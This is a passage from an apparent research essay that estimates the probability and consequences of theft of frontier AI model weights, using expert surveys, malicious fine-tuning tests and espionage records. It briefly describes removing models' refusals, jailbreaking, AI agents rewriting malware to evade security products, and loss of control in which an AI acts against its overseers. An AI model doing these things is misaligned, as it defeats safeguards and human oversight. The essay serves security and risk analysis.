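A forecaster who believes these numbers should assign a 5% probability to the developer announcing a theft this year and a 20% probability to a theft happening this year. Prediction markets can usually settle only questions about announcements, so their prices need converting before they are used as p. Records of known thefts need a similar correction.

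If the probability of an announcement is 5%, and detection and disclosure each have a probability of 50%, then the probability of theft is 5% divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. In practice, the probabilities of detection and disclosure are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With the same 5%, the probability of theft is about 8% if they are each 80%, and about 56% if they are each 30%.

The conversion also differs between attackers. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, whereas a spy would prefer that nobody finds out. In the earlier table of thieves, criminals and insiders had a 3% chance of stealing the weights, and states had a 7% chance. Suppose developers detect 80% of thefts by criminals and insiders and disclose 60% of those they detect, but detect only 20% of thefts by states and disclose 30% of those. The probability of an announced theft is then 1.44%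 for criminals and insiders and 0.42% for states. Criminals and insiders would account for more than three quarters of the announcements but less than a third of the thefts.

A forecasting question's deadline further lowers the probability that a theft is announced in time. Fireworks discovered a first intrusion on 6 October 2026. 林 reports that the company's initial notice said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October attackers got in again, through a cloud provider. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this second intrusion the same day but did not mention model weights in its updated notice until 9 November. A question about whether Fireworks would announce unauthorised access to weights by the end of October would have resolved to "no", although the access had already happened.

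News of these events can also come from sources other than the developer. Bloomberg used documents and an unnamed source to report the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, and the LLaMA leak became public knowledge because anyone could download the files. In the example with a 20% chance of theft, suppose that one in ten thefts the developer doesn't disclose becomes known in some other way. The probability that the public learns of a theft is then 6.5%, compared with a 5% probability that the developer announces one.

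Naming the culprit can take much longer, and may never happen. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), investigators attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, but the company's notice did not name the group. US agencies named six companies in the distillation case, almost two years after the earliest activity they described. That case also shows why the wording of a forecasting question matters. "Will the US government accuse a Chinese company of stealing an American AI model?" could resolve to "yes" because of the September advisory, even if no one took any weights.

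## The risk if the weights stay closed and the risk if they are stolen

No theft of a leading model's weights has yet led to a catastrophe, so analysts cannot estimate R_C or R_O by counting cases. Instead, researchers ask experts for probabilities, model how an attack might unfold, and test what an AI model can do with its safeguards removed. Most of this work concerns biological weapons, and hardly any of it directly compares a closed model with a stolen one.

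### Expert forecasts with and without safeguards

The survey that comes closest is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

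The participants then revised their forecasts, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, with or without new safeguards. One safeguard was to keep the weights of all frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). Another was to legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

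| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters reacted similarly to the new AI abilities, according to a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

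Using 0.4% as R_C and 1.25% as R_O would overstate the effect of a theft, because DNA screening also works against someone with a stolen model, who still has to order the material. A fair comparison has to include screening in both branches or in neither. With closed weights and anti-jailbreaking measures but no screening, the risk should lie between 0.4% and 1.25%, as long as the experts thought that screening reduces the risk.

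Suppose that each safeguard removes the same proportion of the risk that AI adds. This added risk is 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 points with both, so either safeguard alone would leave about a third of the 0.95 points and bring the total risk to about 0.61%. If screening is already compulsory, R_C is 0.4% and R_O is 0.61%, a gap of 0.21 points. If there is no screening, R_C is 0.61% and R_O is 1.25%, a gap of 0.64 points. The equal split is only an assumption, but under it, a law requiring screening of DNA orders could cut the increase in risk from a theft to about a third.

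The survey also concerns frontier models in general. Its closed-weights condition would apply to every developer, which no single company can bring about. The 1.25% describes a world without new safeguards, in which some models are open and others closed. A theft from one developer changes little if attackers can already download an equally good model, but it could undo much of what the policy achieved if every other developer keeps its weights secure. The figures illustrate how much the risk might differ between the two branches, but they do not measure the risk from any particular model.

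The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever help from AI the experts already expected by then. It is therefore also not quite a baseline risk in the formula's sense.

### Testing the forecasts against laboratory work

Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the annual risk had reached 1.5% by then.

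A later survey casts doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the o3 result. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though they were forecasting a slightly broader harm that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents differed from those in the first survey, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but people may overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds.

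The same survey accompanied an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The half of the experiment in which participants had AI is unusually informative about R_O, because some of the models ran without their biological safeguards, much as a stolen copy would. Among participants with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. The forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median forecast for an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

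If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly five and four people. A trial this small could easily miss a real benefit. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now far behind the best. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with limited training perform at or above the level of experts on biology tasks done at a computer. An estimate of R_O therefore depends heavily on how much the need for practical laboratory skill still holds attackers back, and on how long it will continue to do so. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed particular results from a repeat of the trial. The median forecast was 0.7% if AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded, which is close to the 1.25% in the earlier study.

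### Building the estimate from its parts

An analyst can estimate each step leading to an outcome instead of estimating the final probability directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It starts with the number of people at three levels of scientific training, then estimates what share of them could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

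Righetti puts the annual risk at 0.15% without advanced AI help. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists are. The 90% range for the 1.05% estimate is 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a lower median of 0.6%, after seeing Righetti's numbers.

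The 1.05% estimate assumes no safeguards, so it is closer to R_O than to R_C. An analyst could obtain R_C by estimating the proportion of attackers the safeguards stop. If the safeguards denied nine in ten attackers any useful help, the added risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, and R_C would be about 0.24%. The red-team tests in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could supply evidence for that proportion.

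Estimating each step separately also makes it easier to spot connections that a single overall guess might hide. If AI makes attacks easier, more people may attempt them. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates, and shows that easier attacks and more attempts together do far more damage than either would alone. A developer's tests can measure the first effect but provide almost no evidence about the second.

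### Training a model for misuse on purpose

Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to R_O because they examine the model that the developer intends to release, and a thief can change that model. The versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for misuse and tested in 2025 are closer to what a thief could have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), which reports those tests, assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch. Many plausible thieves fit that description.

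The retrained model refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. Human experts outperformed it at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It fell short of o3 in cybersecurity. These results fit the conclusion in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model stayed below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

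Wallace and colleagues also found that roughly halving the biological material in early training made little difference to the model's biological abilities. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may still be the best way to reduce R_O, but this result suggests that reducing the material is not enough.

A developer of closed models could run the same tests to find out what a thief would get. The results would be scores, not probabilities, so the developer would need a model such as Righetti's to turn them into R_O. The tests would also show only what OpenAI's methods could draw out in the time available, and a state with good engineers might draw out more over several years.

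To represent what attackers can get from a closed model, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. They treated it as an upper bound, which is sensible when deciding whether to publish another model's weights. But an analyst who used the same bound for R_C would overestimate R_C and so underestimate the difference between R_O and R_C. Closed and stolen models would look almost equally dangerous, and theft would seem hardly to matter.

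### Secret use, sale and public release

A stolen model is effectively open to the thief, but the thief may not share it. In the short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers what various attackers would gain. A state could use the model for surveillance or weapons development. It would be unlikely to publish the weights, because revealing the theft could harm its diplomatic relations. It might sell a copy to another government, though Banerjee doubts that the price would be high if open models are only a few months behind. Activists who believe that AI should be open might publish the weights.

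Banerjee also argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access, because the original developer would have more chips and lower costs. This seems right for ordinary customers, but a criminal group would sell services the developer refuses to provide. Its customers might pay a high price for a model that helps with fraud or hacking and keeps no records the police could use. The group would also have a reason to limit access, since having more customers makes it more likely that one is an investigator.

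After a public leak, one skilled person can remove the model's refusals and post the result, as people have done with many open models. Others can then use that version without knowing any machine learning. Stolen weights may still spread less widely than officially released ones, because reputable cloud companies would hesitate to host a stolen model and few individuals own enough chips to run a very large one.

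Righetti's figures can be used to gauge roughly how much these differences could matter. The 0.9 points of added risk apply if anyone can use the AI. Suppose that a criminal group's service reaches only 1% as many people, but its customers are 20 times as likely as others to attempt an attack. Suppose also that a state gives no outsider access, but there is a one in ten chance that its copy becomes public.

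| What happens to the stolen copy | Added annual risk of an epidemic started by an individual |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes it | 0.9 points |
| Criminals sell access | 0.18 points |
| A state keeps it secret, with a one in ten chance of a leak | 0.09 points |

The assumptions about criminals and states are invented, but a tenfold difference is plausible, and it is one reason to use the formula's sum over attacker classes rather than a single R_O. But the ranking applies only to this harm. For a cyberattack on a power grid, the state with a secret copy might well be the most dangerous of the three.

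### The cost of running the copy

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that stolen weights may become less valuable if developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power for each answer. The thief saves only the cost of training, and the paper cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given standard falls about fourfold each year. If each task takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

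The argument is strongest for harm that requires heavy use of the model. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a hacking operation using 10 billion tokens a day would cost $50,000 a day. A hundredfold increase would bring that to $5 million a day, too much for most criminals. But someone planning a single attack might need only 10 million tokens in total, which would cost $50 at RAND's price and $5,000 after the same increase. A thief with few users would pay more, because much of the hardware would stand idle. High running costs therefore reduce R_O for mass fraud much more than for a biological attack by one person.

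More computing power also helps with some tasks much more than others. Ord expects the largest gains where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and where the work takes a human a long time. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of their model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, the results did not improve. This was only one way of using extra computing power, but it suggests that a thief with little computing power may be at no disadvantage on some dangerous tasks.

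Ord's argument depends on larger training runs bringing smaller gains, as reports suggested they were when he wrote. If training again accounts for most of a model's ability, stealing the weights saves the thief more.

### What defenders can do after a theft

A developer that discovers a theft can warn others. DNA companies could then tighten their checks, software makers could release security updates sooner, and cloud companies could look for customers running the stolen model. The developer could also give defenders early access to its own copy so they can find weaknesses before the thief does. *Beyond the Binary*, a set of proposals on open-weight AI, recommends that governments invest in resilience, which helps against any copy of a model, however it was obtained.

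If the thief offers the model to the public, the developer can probably recognise it. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, which the developer could try on a suspicious service. This test would not expose a state that runs its copy only on its own machines.

These measures reduce R_O only for thefts that somebody notices in time. Suppose a prompt warning would halve the risk after a theft by a state, but developers detect only a fifth of such thefts. The average R_O for states then falls by a tenth. An analyst who assumes a full response to every theft is also assuming that developers detect every theft in time.

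Attackers may also move faster than some defences. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Rushing out many such fixes after a theft could therefore help attackers for a time. The finding also suggests that a stolen model would add less to this danger than it might seem, since anyone can already download a model that can turn fixes into attacks.

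### How long until open models catch up

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means. For a theft, it is the difference between R_O and R_C, both of which account for all other available models. As open models improve, this difference shrinks, mostly because R_C rises. Once a free model matches the stolen one, the theft adds no further risk, although the world is no safer than before.

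The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's earlier estimate on the same index was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds a recent gap of about two to three and a half months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Other tests give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The secret benchmarks are probably the better guide to real ability, because developers cannot train on the questions. The analyses also disagree about the size of past gaps. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap around January 2025, while yaroslavvb puts the widest, almost ten months, around December 2024.

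These estimates are consistent with a window of two to ten months, and the choice affects how much risk theft adds. In the earlier five-year example, theft added about 0.7 points to the total when a stolen copy remained dangerous for one year. It would add only about 0.25 points if the copy remained dangerous for four months.

The published gaps usually run from one model's release to another's, but a thief may steal a model before its release. If open models are four months behind, someone who steals a model three months before its release has about seven months in which nobody else has it except the developer and its early users. The window for a specific danger can also differ from the average, since an open model may match a closed one in general ability and still be much worse at virology or hacking. Some effects of a theft also outlast the window, for example if the thief uses the model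 to break into systems and stays there after better models appear.

### Misuse, loss of control and military advantage

So far the harm has mostly been misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to hurt others. Filters, monitoring and account bans exist largely to prevent this, so R_O can be many times R_C if these safeguards work well. If they are easy to bypass, R_C is already high and a theft adds less. Better safeguards lower the total risk but increase the share of it that comes from theft.

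Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. Here the developer is itself a major source of risk, because it runs its most capable models on a large scale and often before anyone else has them. A thief adds a second place where things can go wrong, probably with weaker monitoring and perhaps after stripping out the safety training. On the other hand, the thief may have far fewer chips. A theft could also make both sides hurry. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster, which a country that is behind could steal in order to overtake the leader. The leader might respond by cutting back on its own safety checks, and an estimate of R_O should include that risk as well. (A model that escapes by itself belongs in the separate term s.)

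R_O may therefore exceed R_C by a smaller factor for loss of control than for misuse, but the formula uses the difference between them, not the ratio. Suppose a theft raises the risk of misuse from 0.1% to 1% and the risk of loss of control from 5% to 6%. The risk of misuse grows tenfold and the risk of loss of control by only a fifth, but the risk of loss of control rises slightly more in percentage points (1 versus 0.9).

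If the harm is that a rival state gains a significant military lead over the developer's country, the risk depends almost entirely on who steals the weights. A theft by criminals matters only if they pass the weights on. A public leak gives the model to the rival, but also to everyone else. The worst case is a secret theft by the rival, especially if the model is unreleased and the rival has enough chips to use it widely. R_C is still above zero, because the rival can buy access to some closed models, imitate them or build its own. The advantage from a theft may also be brief, because a state that steals one model will fall behind again within months if it cannot keep stealing or developing better ones.

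## Estimating theft from records of espionage and breaches

One way to estimate p is to divide the number of past thefts by the number of opportunities for theft. For the weights of leading models, the number of thefts appears to be zero. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that both companies sit at or just below RAND's security level 3. Anthropic disputes this and objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The article discusses how easily states could steal the weights but mentions no actual theft, which is the latest indirect sign that none is publicly known.

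The breach at Fireworks AI comes closest to a known theft of model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in the first intrusion, in early October, but does not say whose models they were. Fireworks sells access to open models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*), so many of its customers' models are probably adapted versions of weights that anyone can download. Fireworks links the intruders to a group that resells stolen access to language models, which doesn't require the weights. Even if the intruders copied a usable model, the case would be evidence about a hosting company's security, not a leading developer's.

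In October 2026 the FBI also arrested an OpenAI engineer. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the engineer was charged with, but not convicted of, secretly installing a recording device. A microphone picks up conversations, so at most this would be a theft of research methods.

### What a record of zero implies

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers had weights worth stealing from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, and that none were stolen. That is 20 lab-years, where a lab-year is one developer exposed to theft for one year. If the hazard rate is h per lab-year, the chance of no theft over that period is exp(−20h), which falls to 5% when 20h is about 3, or h is about 0.15. This is an example of the rule of three: after n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. The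 upper bound of 0.15 here corresponds to about a 14% chance of theft per developer per year.

To get a best estimate rather than an upper bound, an analyst can start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible theft rates before seeing any data, and update it on the record. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for people who want to assume little, and in this case it adds half an event to the count. Half a theft in 20 lab-years gives a mean of 2.5% a year. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, adds a whole event and gives 5%. The twofold difference comes entirely from the prior, since the data are the same.

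Reclassifying a single case would change the estimate even more. If an analyst counted the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA as a theft, the Jeffreys mean would triple, from 2.5% to 7.5%. Another year without a theft would have a much smaller effect. Adding five lab-years for 2026 would lower the mean to 2% and the upper bound from 15% to 12%.

These figures assume that every theft becomes public. If only half do, 20 lab-years of records provide as much evidence as ten lab-years with complete reporting, so the upper bound rises to 30% and the Jeffreys mean to 5%.

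For some attackers the correction is far larger. In the earlier example, the public heard of only 6% of thefts by states. At that rate, 20 lab-years of records are equivalent to 1.2 lab-years in which every theft became public. The upper bound is then 2.5 thefts per developer per year, or a 92% chance of at least one. For criminals and insiders, where the public heard of 48% of thefts, the upper bound is about 0.31 thefts per developer per year. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore modest evidence against frequent theft by criminals, and almost no evidence against theft by intelligence services.

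### The chance of a theft nobody noticed

A developer that has seen no sign of a theft can't conclude that there was none. Imagine 100 developers, each with a 20% chance of losing its weights this year and a 50% chance of detecting the loss. Twenty lose their weights and ten of them notice. Of the 90 that have noticed nothing, ten have lost their weights anyway, which is 11%. In general, if p is the chance of theft and d the chance of detection, the chance that a theft has happened despite the silence is

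p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If d is 20%, the quiet year lowers the estimate only from 20% to 17%. An outsider learns only of thefts that become public, and so should replace d with the chance that a theft becomes public. If the developer in the first example discloses half of the thefts it detects, that chance is 25%, and the outsider's estimate after a quiet year is 16%.

The longer a developer keeps the same model, the less certain it can be that the weights haven't been stolen. If the chance of theft is 20% a year, the chance of a theft within four years is 59%. If half of such thefts would have been discovered by then, and none has been, there is still a 42% chance that someone has the weights.

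If someone stole a model last year, the formula's stolen branch applies to it from the start of this year. With the R_C of 0.1% and R_O of 2% used earlier, an 11% chance of a past, unnoticed theft gives a total risk of 0.31%, before counting any new attempts to steal the model.

Developers have little evidence from which to estimate d, and an example from another industry is discouraging. David reports that in the Fireworks breach, an attacker used the company's valid credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data on 7 October without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber found out two days later because Fireworks told it. Monitoring systems can miss this kind of theft because a thief using a real password can behave much like an employee at work.

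### Counting other thefts

Analysts have no cases of weight theft to count, so they estimate its frequency from a reference class, a set of similar past events. The table gives rough rates for several reference classes. Each rate depends on which cases and periods are included.

| Cases | Known losses | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies in the Manhattan Project | 5 | About 130,000 workers at the peak | 0.004% of workers |
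| The same spies | 5 | The 1,000 most important staff | 0.5% of staff |
| Large losses of secrets from the NSA and CIA, 2010–2019 | 4 or 5 | 20 agency-years | 20–25% a year |
| Code or trade secrets reached at Google and Microsoft, disclosed 2010–2024 | 4 | 30 company-years | 13% a year |
| AI secrets taken from leading developers, 2022–2025 | 2 | 20 lab-years | 10% a year |

**The Manhattan Project.** Historians have identified at least five people who passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the American atomic bomb project: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, George Koval and Oscar Seborer. Their information helped Soviet scientists build a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which they tested in August 1949. An analyst relying on public records at that time would have counted none of the five, just as an analyst today counts no stolen frontier models. Fuchs confessed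 in January 1950, Koval's role became public in 2007, and Seborer's became public in 2019.

The estimated rate of spying depends almost entirely on which workers are counted. Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers built or ran factories and knew little worth passing on, so 0.004% is too low for people with real access. The 0.5% figure is probably too high, because Greenglass was a machinist and hardly one of the project's 1,000 most important people. The case is also famous because the spies succeeded, so analysts who use it without also considering projects that kept their secrets overstate how often spying works.

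**American intelligence agencies.** Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a very large collection of NSA documents in 2013. The authorities later found that another contractor, Harold Martin, had about 50 terabytes of material, and that an NSA employee, Nghia Pho, had taken secret files home. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing material about them in March 2017. The table counts these losses as four or five because nobody has publicly established where the Shadow Brokers got the NSA tools, and the source may have been one of the other cases.

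The CIA's internal review put that loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also found that the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the data for its own use. This is strong evidence that the known cases understate the true number, at least for thefts that the thieves keep secret. However, an analyst who picks the 2010s because of these scandals will get a higher rate than one who picks the period at random. The count also covers the loss of any large body of secrets, whereas p concerns one named model.

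Two of these cases are relevant to weight theft because they show that file size alone does not stop an insider whose employer leaves copying unrestricted. Dean puts a leading model at about two terabytes. Martin accumulated about 25 times that volume, and Schulte may also have taken many times two terabytes.

In January 2010, Google announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. In December 2020, Microsoft disclosed that the SolarWinds hackers had viewed its source code. In March 2022, the gang Lapsus$, which included teenagers, published code from Microsoft products. In March 2024, Microsoft said that the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard had accessed some of its code.

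At least one of the four incidents may not be a theft, since viewing code is different from copying it. A large company also has thousands of code collections, and theft from any of them adds to the count. Both factors push the estimated rate up, as does the choice of two companies known to have had breaches. Companies that lose code without losing customers' data often have no duty to announce it, which pushes the rate down. The cases are also not independent, because one capable gang can produce a cluster of thefts in an otherwise quiet period. Within weeks of its attack on Microsoft, Lapsus$ also took data from Nvidia and Samsung.

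**AI developers** are the closest reference class, with two known cases. Starting in May 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. US prosecutors brought charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

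Neither thief is known to have taken weights, so the 10% is a rate for theft of valuable AI secrets in general. Ding was charged almost two years after his first uploads, and the OpenAI case took more than a year to become public. Some thefts from 2024 and 2025 may therefore be missing from the count only because they are recent. Counting convictions instead would add further delay and leave out every case where the company chose to dismiss an employee quietly.

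The rates in the table run from 10% to 25% a year per organisation, for events that are mostly easier than stealing a particular model. If one in five such losses at an AI developer included usable weights, p would be 2% to 5% a year, close to the estimates from the record of zero thefts. The one in five is a guess, so this agreement is weak support for either figure. But a p of 0.01% a year is hard to defend given these rates, because weights would have to be about a thousand times safer than the other secrets of well-defended organisations.

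Rates like these count successes per organisation per year, not per attempt. Failed attempts rarely become public, though some leave public traces. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic told US regulators that people had sought jobs with it under false identities. An analyst can estimate p directly from a yearly rate without knowing how many such people there are, but needs that number to predict how p will change if twice as many try.

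### From one spy to one theft

Dean estimates the risk from insiders separately, as part of the AI 2027 scenario. The forecast assumes that about 0.5% of the leading US company's staff with privileged access are compromised, meaning they leak secrets to the rival country as spies or under pressure. Dean considers this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. In the forecast, the share of compromised staff peaks at 1% in 2026, and the company cuts the number of people with privileged access to about 200 in 2027.

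If each of the 200 people has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 87%. At the rate for the Manhattan Project's whole workforce, it is 0.8%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which people the analyst counts.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance that at least one person is compromised. If the true share is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the average is still 0.5%, but that chance falls from 63% to 51%, because most of the extra spies at the higher rate would be in a company that already has one. Intelligence services also don't recruit at random. A service that wants a single source inside a company may keep trying until it has one and then stop, to avoid the risk of exposure.

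A spy can work at an AI company without stealing its weights. Dean defines employees with privileged access as those who may see more than a tenth of the 20 most useful kilobytes of recent secrets. That is only a few pages of text, which a spy can memorise, but nobody can memorise two terabytes of weights. Dean says that leaking one kilobyte of secrets and leaking two terabytes of weights differ by a factor of around a million, but the two sizes differ by a factor of two billion. To steal the weights, the spy has to reach the systems that hold them, copy a very large file and get it out of the building or through the network. The spy's handlers may also prefer years of notes on research methods to one theft that could expose the spy.

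Each of these conditions lowers the probability. Suppose that half of all compromised employees can reach the weights, that handlers tell 30% of those employees to steal them, and that 40% of the attempts succeed. Each spy has a 6% chance of stealing the weights. Since 0.5% of 200 people is one spy on average, the chance of a theft is just under 6%, about a tenth of the chance that at least one spy is present. All three inputs are invented. A company can influence each of them, for example by restricting access or making large transfers difficult.

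The 0.5% is a share of staff at one moment, while p covers a period such as a year. A spy who stays for five years has five years of opportunities, but an analyst who applies the 63% again each year would count that spy as five separate recruits.

Dean's figures can also be compared with the record so far. Dean assumes that around 1,000 people at a leading US company could work with the weights at the end of 2024. If 0.5% of them were compromised, about five spies had that access, but no theft is publicly known. The public record doesn't show whether the share is too high, spies seldom try to take weights or usually fail, or a theft has gone unnoticed.

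An estimate based only on insider spies misses part of p, because it leaves out hackers, who can steal weights without help from any employee.

### Why past rates may mislead

All these methods assume that the coming year will resemble the years in the record. This is doubtful for AI developers, most obviously because their models have become far more valuable. In 2022 a stolen language model would have been modestly useful to a foreign government. By late 2026 leading models could break into computer systems and do original scientific research, which justifies a much larger operation to steal them.

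A lack of thefts while few attackers were interested in model weights is weak evidence about the risk once many are. Suppose that the hazard has doubled every year since 2022 and that all five developers got through 2026 without a theft. The year 2022 then counts for a sixteenth as much as 2026, and the 25 lab-years are worth fewer than ten at the 2026 rate. This raises the upper bound for 2026 from 12% to 31%. If the doubling continued, the upper bound on the rate for 2027 would be 0.62, which corresponds to a 46% chance of theft.

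Defences are changing too. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and that most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Ding's methods might fail at a company with such precautions. But it is hard to infer a lower rate of theft from these measures, because companies adopt them partly in response to more attempts, which may offset the added protection.

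In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-backed operations. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. The state operator, whom Anthropic's evidence connects to Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products detected the group's malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did.

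Some of the thefts were fast and large. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters gang went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. They also used one stolen developer credential to take full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, an AI developer may detect a theft only after it is complete. From a technology provider, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data, which is close to the size of a leading model.

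Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so nobody can calculate an attack rate from them. It also sees only the attackers it catches using its own models. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. This was research, not theft, but it also suggests that a team far smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's class OC3 can now get into a leading developer's systems.

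Defenders can use AI too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the July 2026 break-in by AI agents.

The hazard rate is roughly the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If AI triples the number of capable groups that try and doubles their chance of success, the hazard rate rises sixfold, so a rate of 2.5% a year becomes 15%. If better defences instead bring the chance of success down to half its original level, the rate rises only to 3.75%. The record contains successes but very few failures, so it provides little evidence about which case is more likely.

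## Estimating theft from security tests

Security tests can supply a count of failed attempts, which the historical record lacks. A developer asks a red team to break into its systems and records whether the team succeeds. If teams reach their target in one test out of ten, an analyst can use that success rate without waiting for a real theft.

That rate applies only to the team, time limit, rules and target used in the test. "Five specialists had two weeks each time and reached an internal server in one of four tests" is a useful result because it includes most of these details. An analyst can learn very little from "The developer passed its red-team test", since the test might have been one person trying for an afternoon.

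Large tests are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and chance strongly affects the results. Suppose red teams fail in five tests out of five. If their true success rate were 45%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so five failures don't rule out a rate that high.

### From one test to a year

To turn a success rate into an annual theft probability, an analyst also needs the number of attempts:

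p = 1 − exp(−attempts per year × success per attempt)

The product in the brackets is the hazard rate. Two attempts a year with a 10% chance each give a hazard rate of 0.2 and a p of 18%. With exactly two attempts, p would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The formula gives slightly less because two is only the average number of attempts, and there may be none in some years and four in others.

The test doesn't measure how many attempts to expect, and there is little other evidence. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If an equally busy foreign service aimed 1% of its operations at one AI developer, that developer would face about 2.3 attempts a year. At a 10% success rate, p would be 21%. If the share were 5%, p would be 68%, and nobody outside the service knows which share is closer to the truth.

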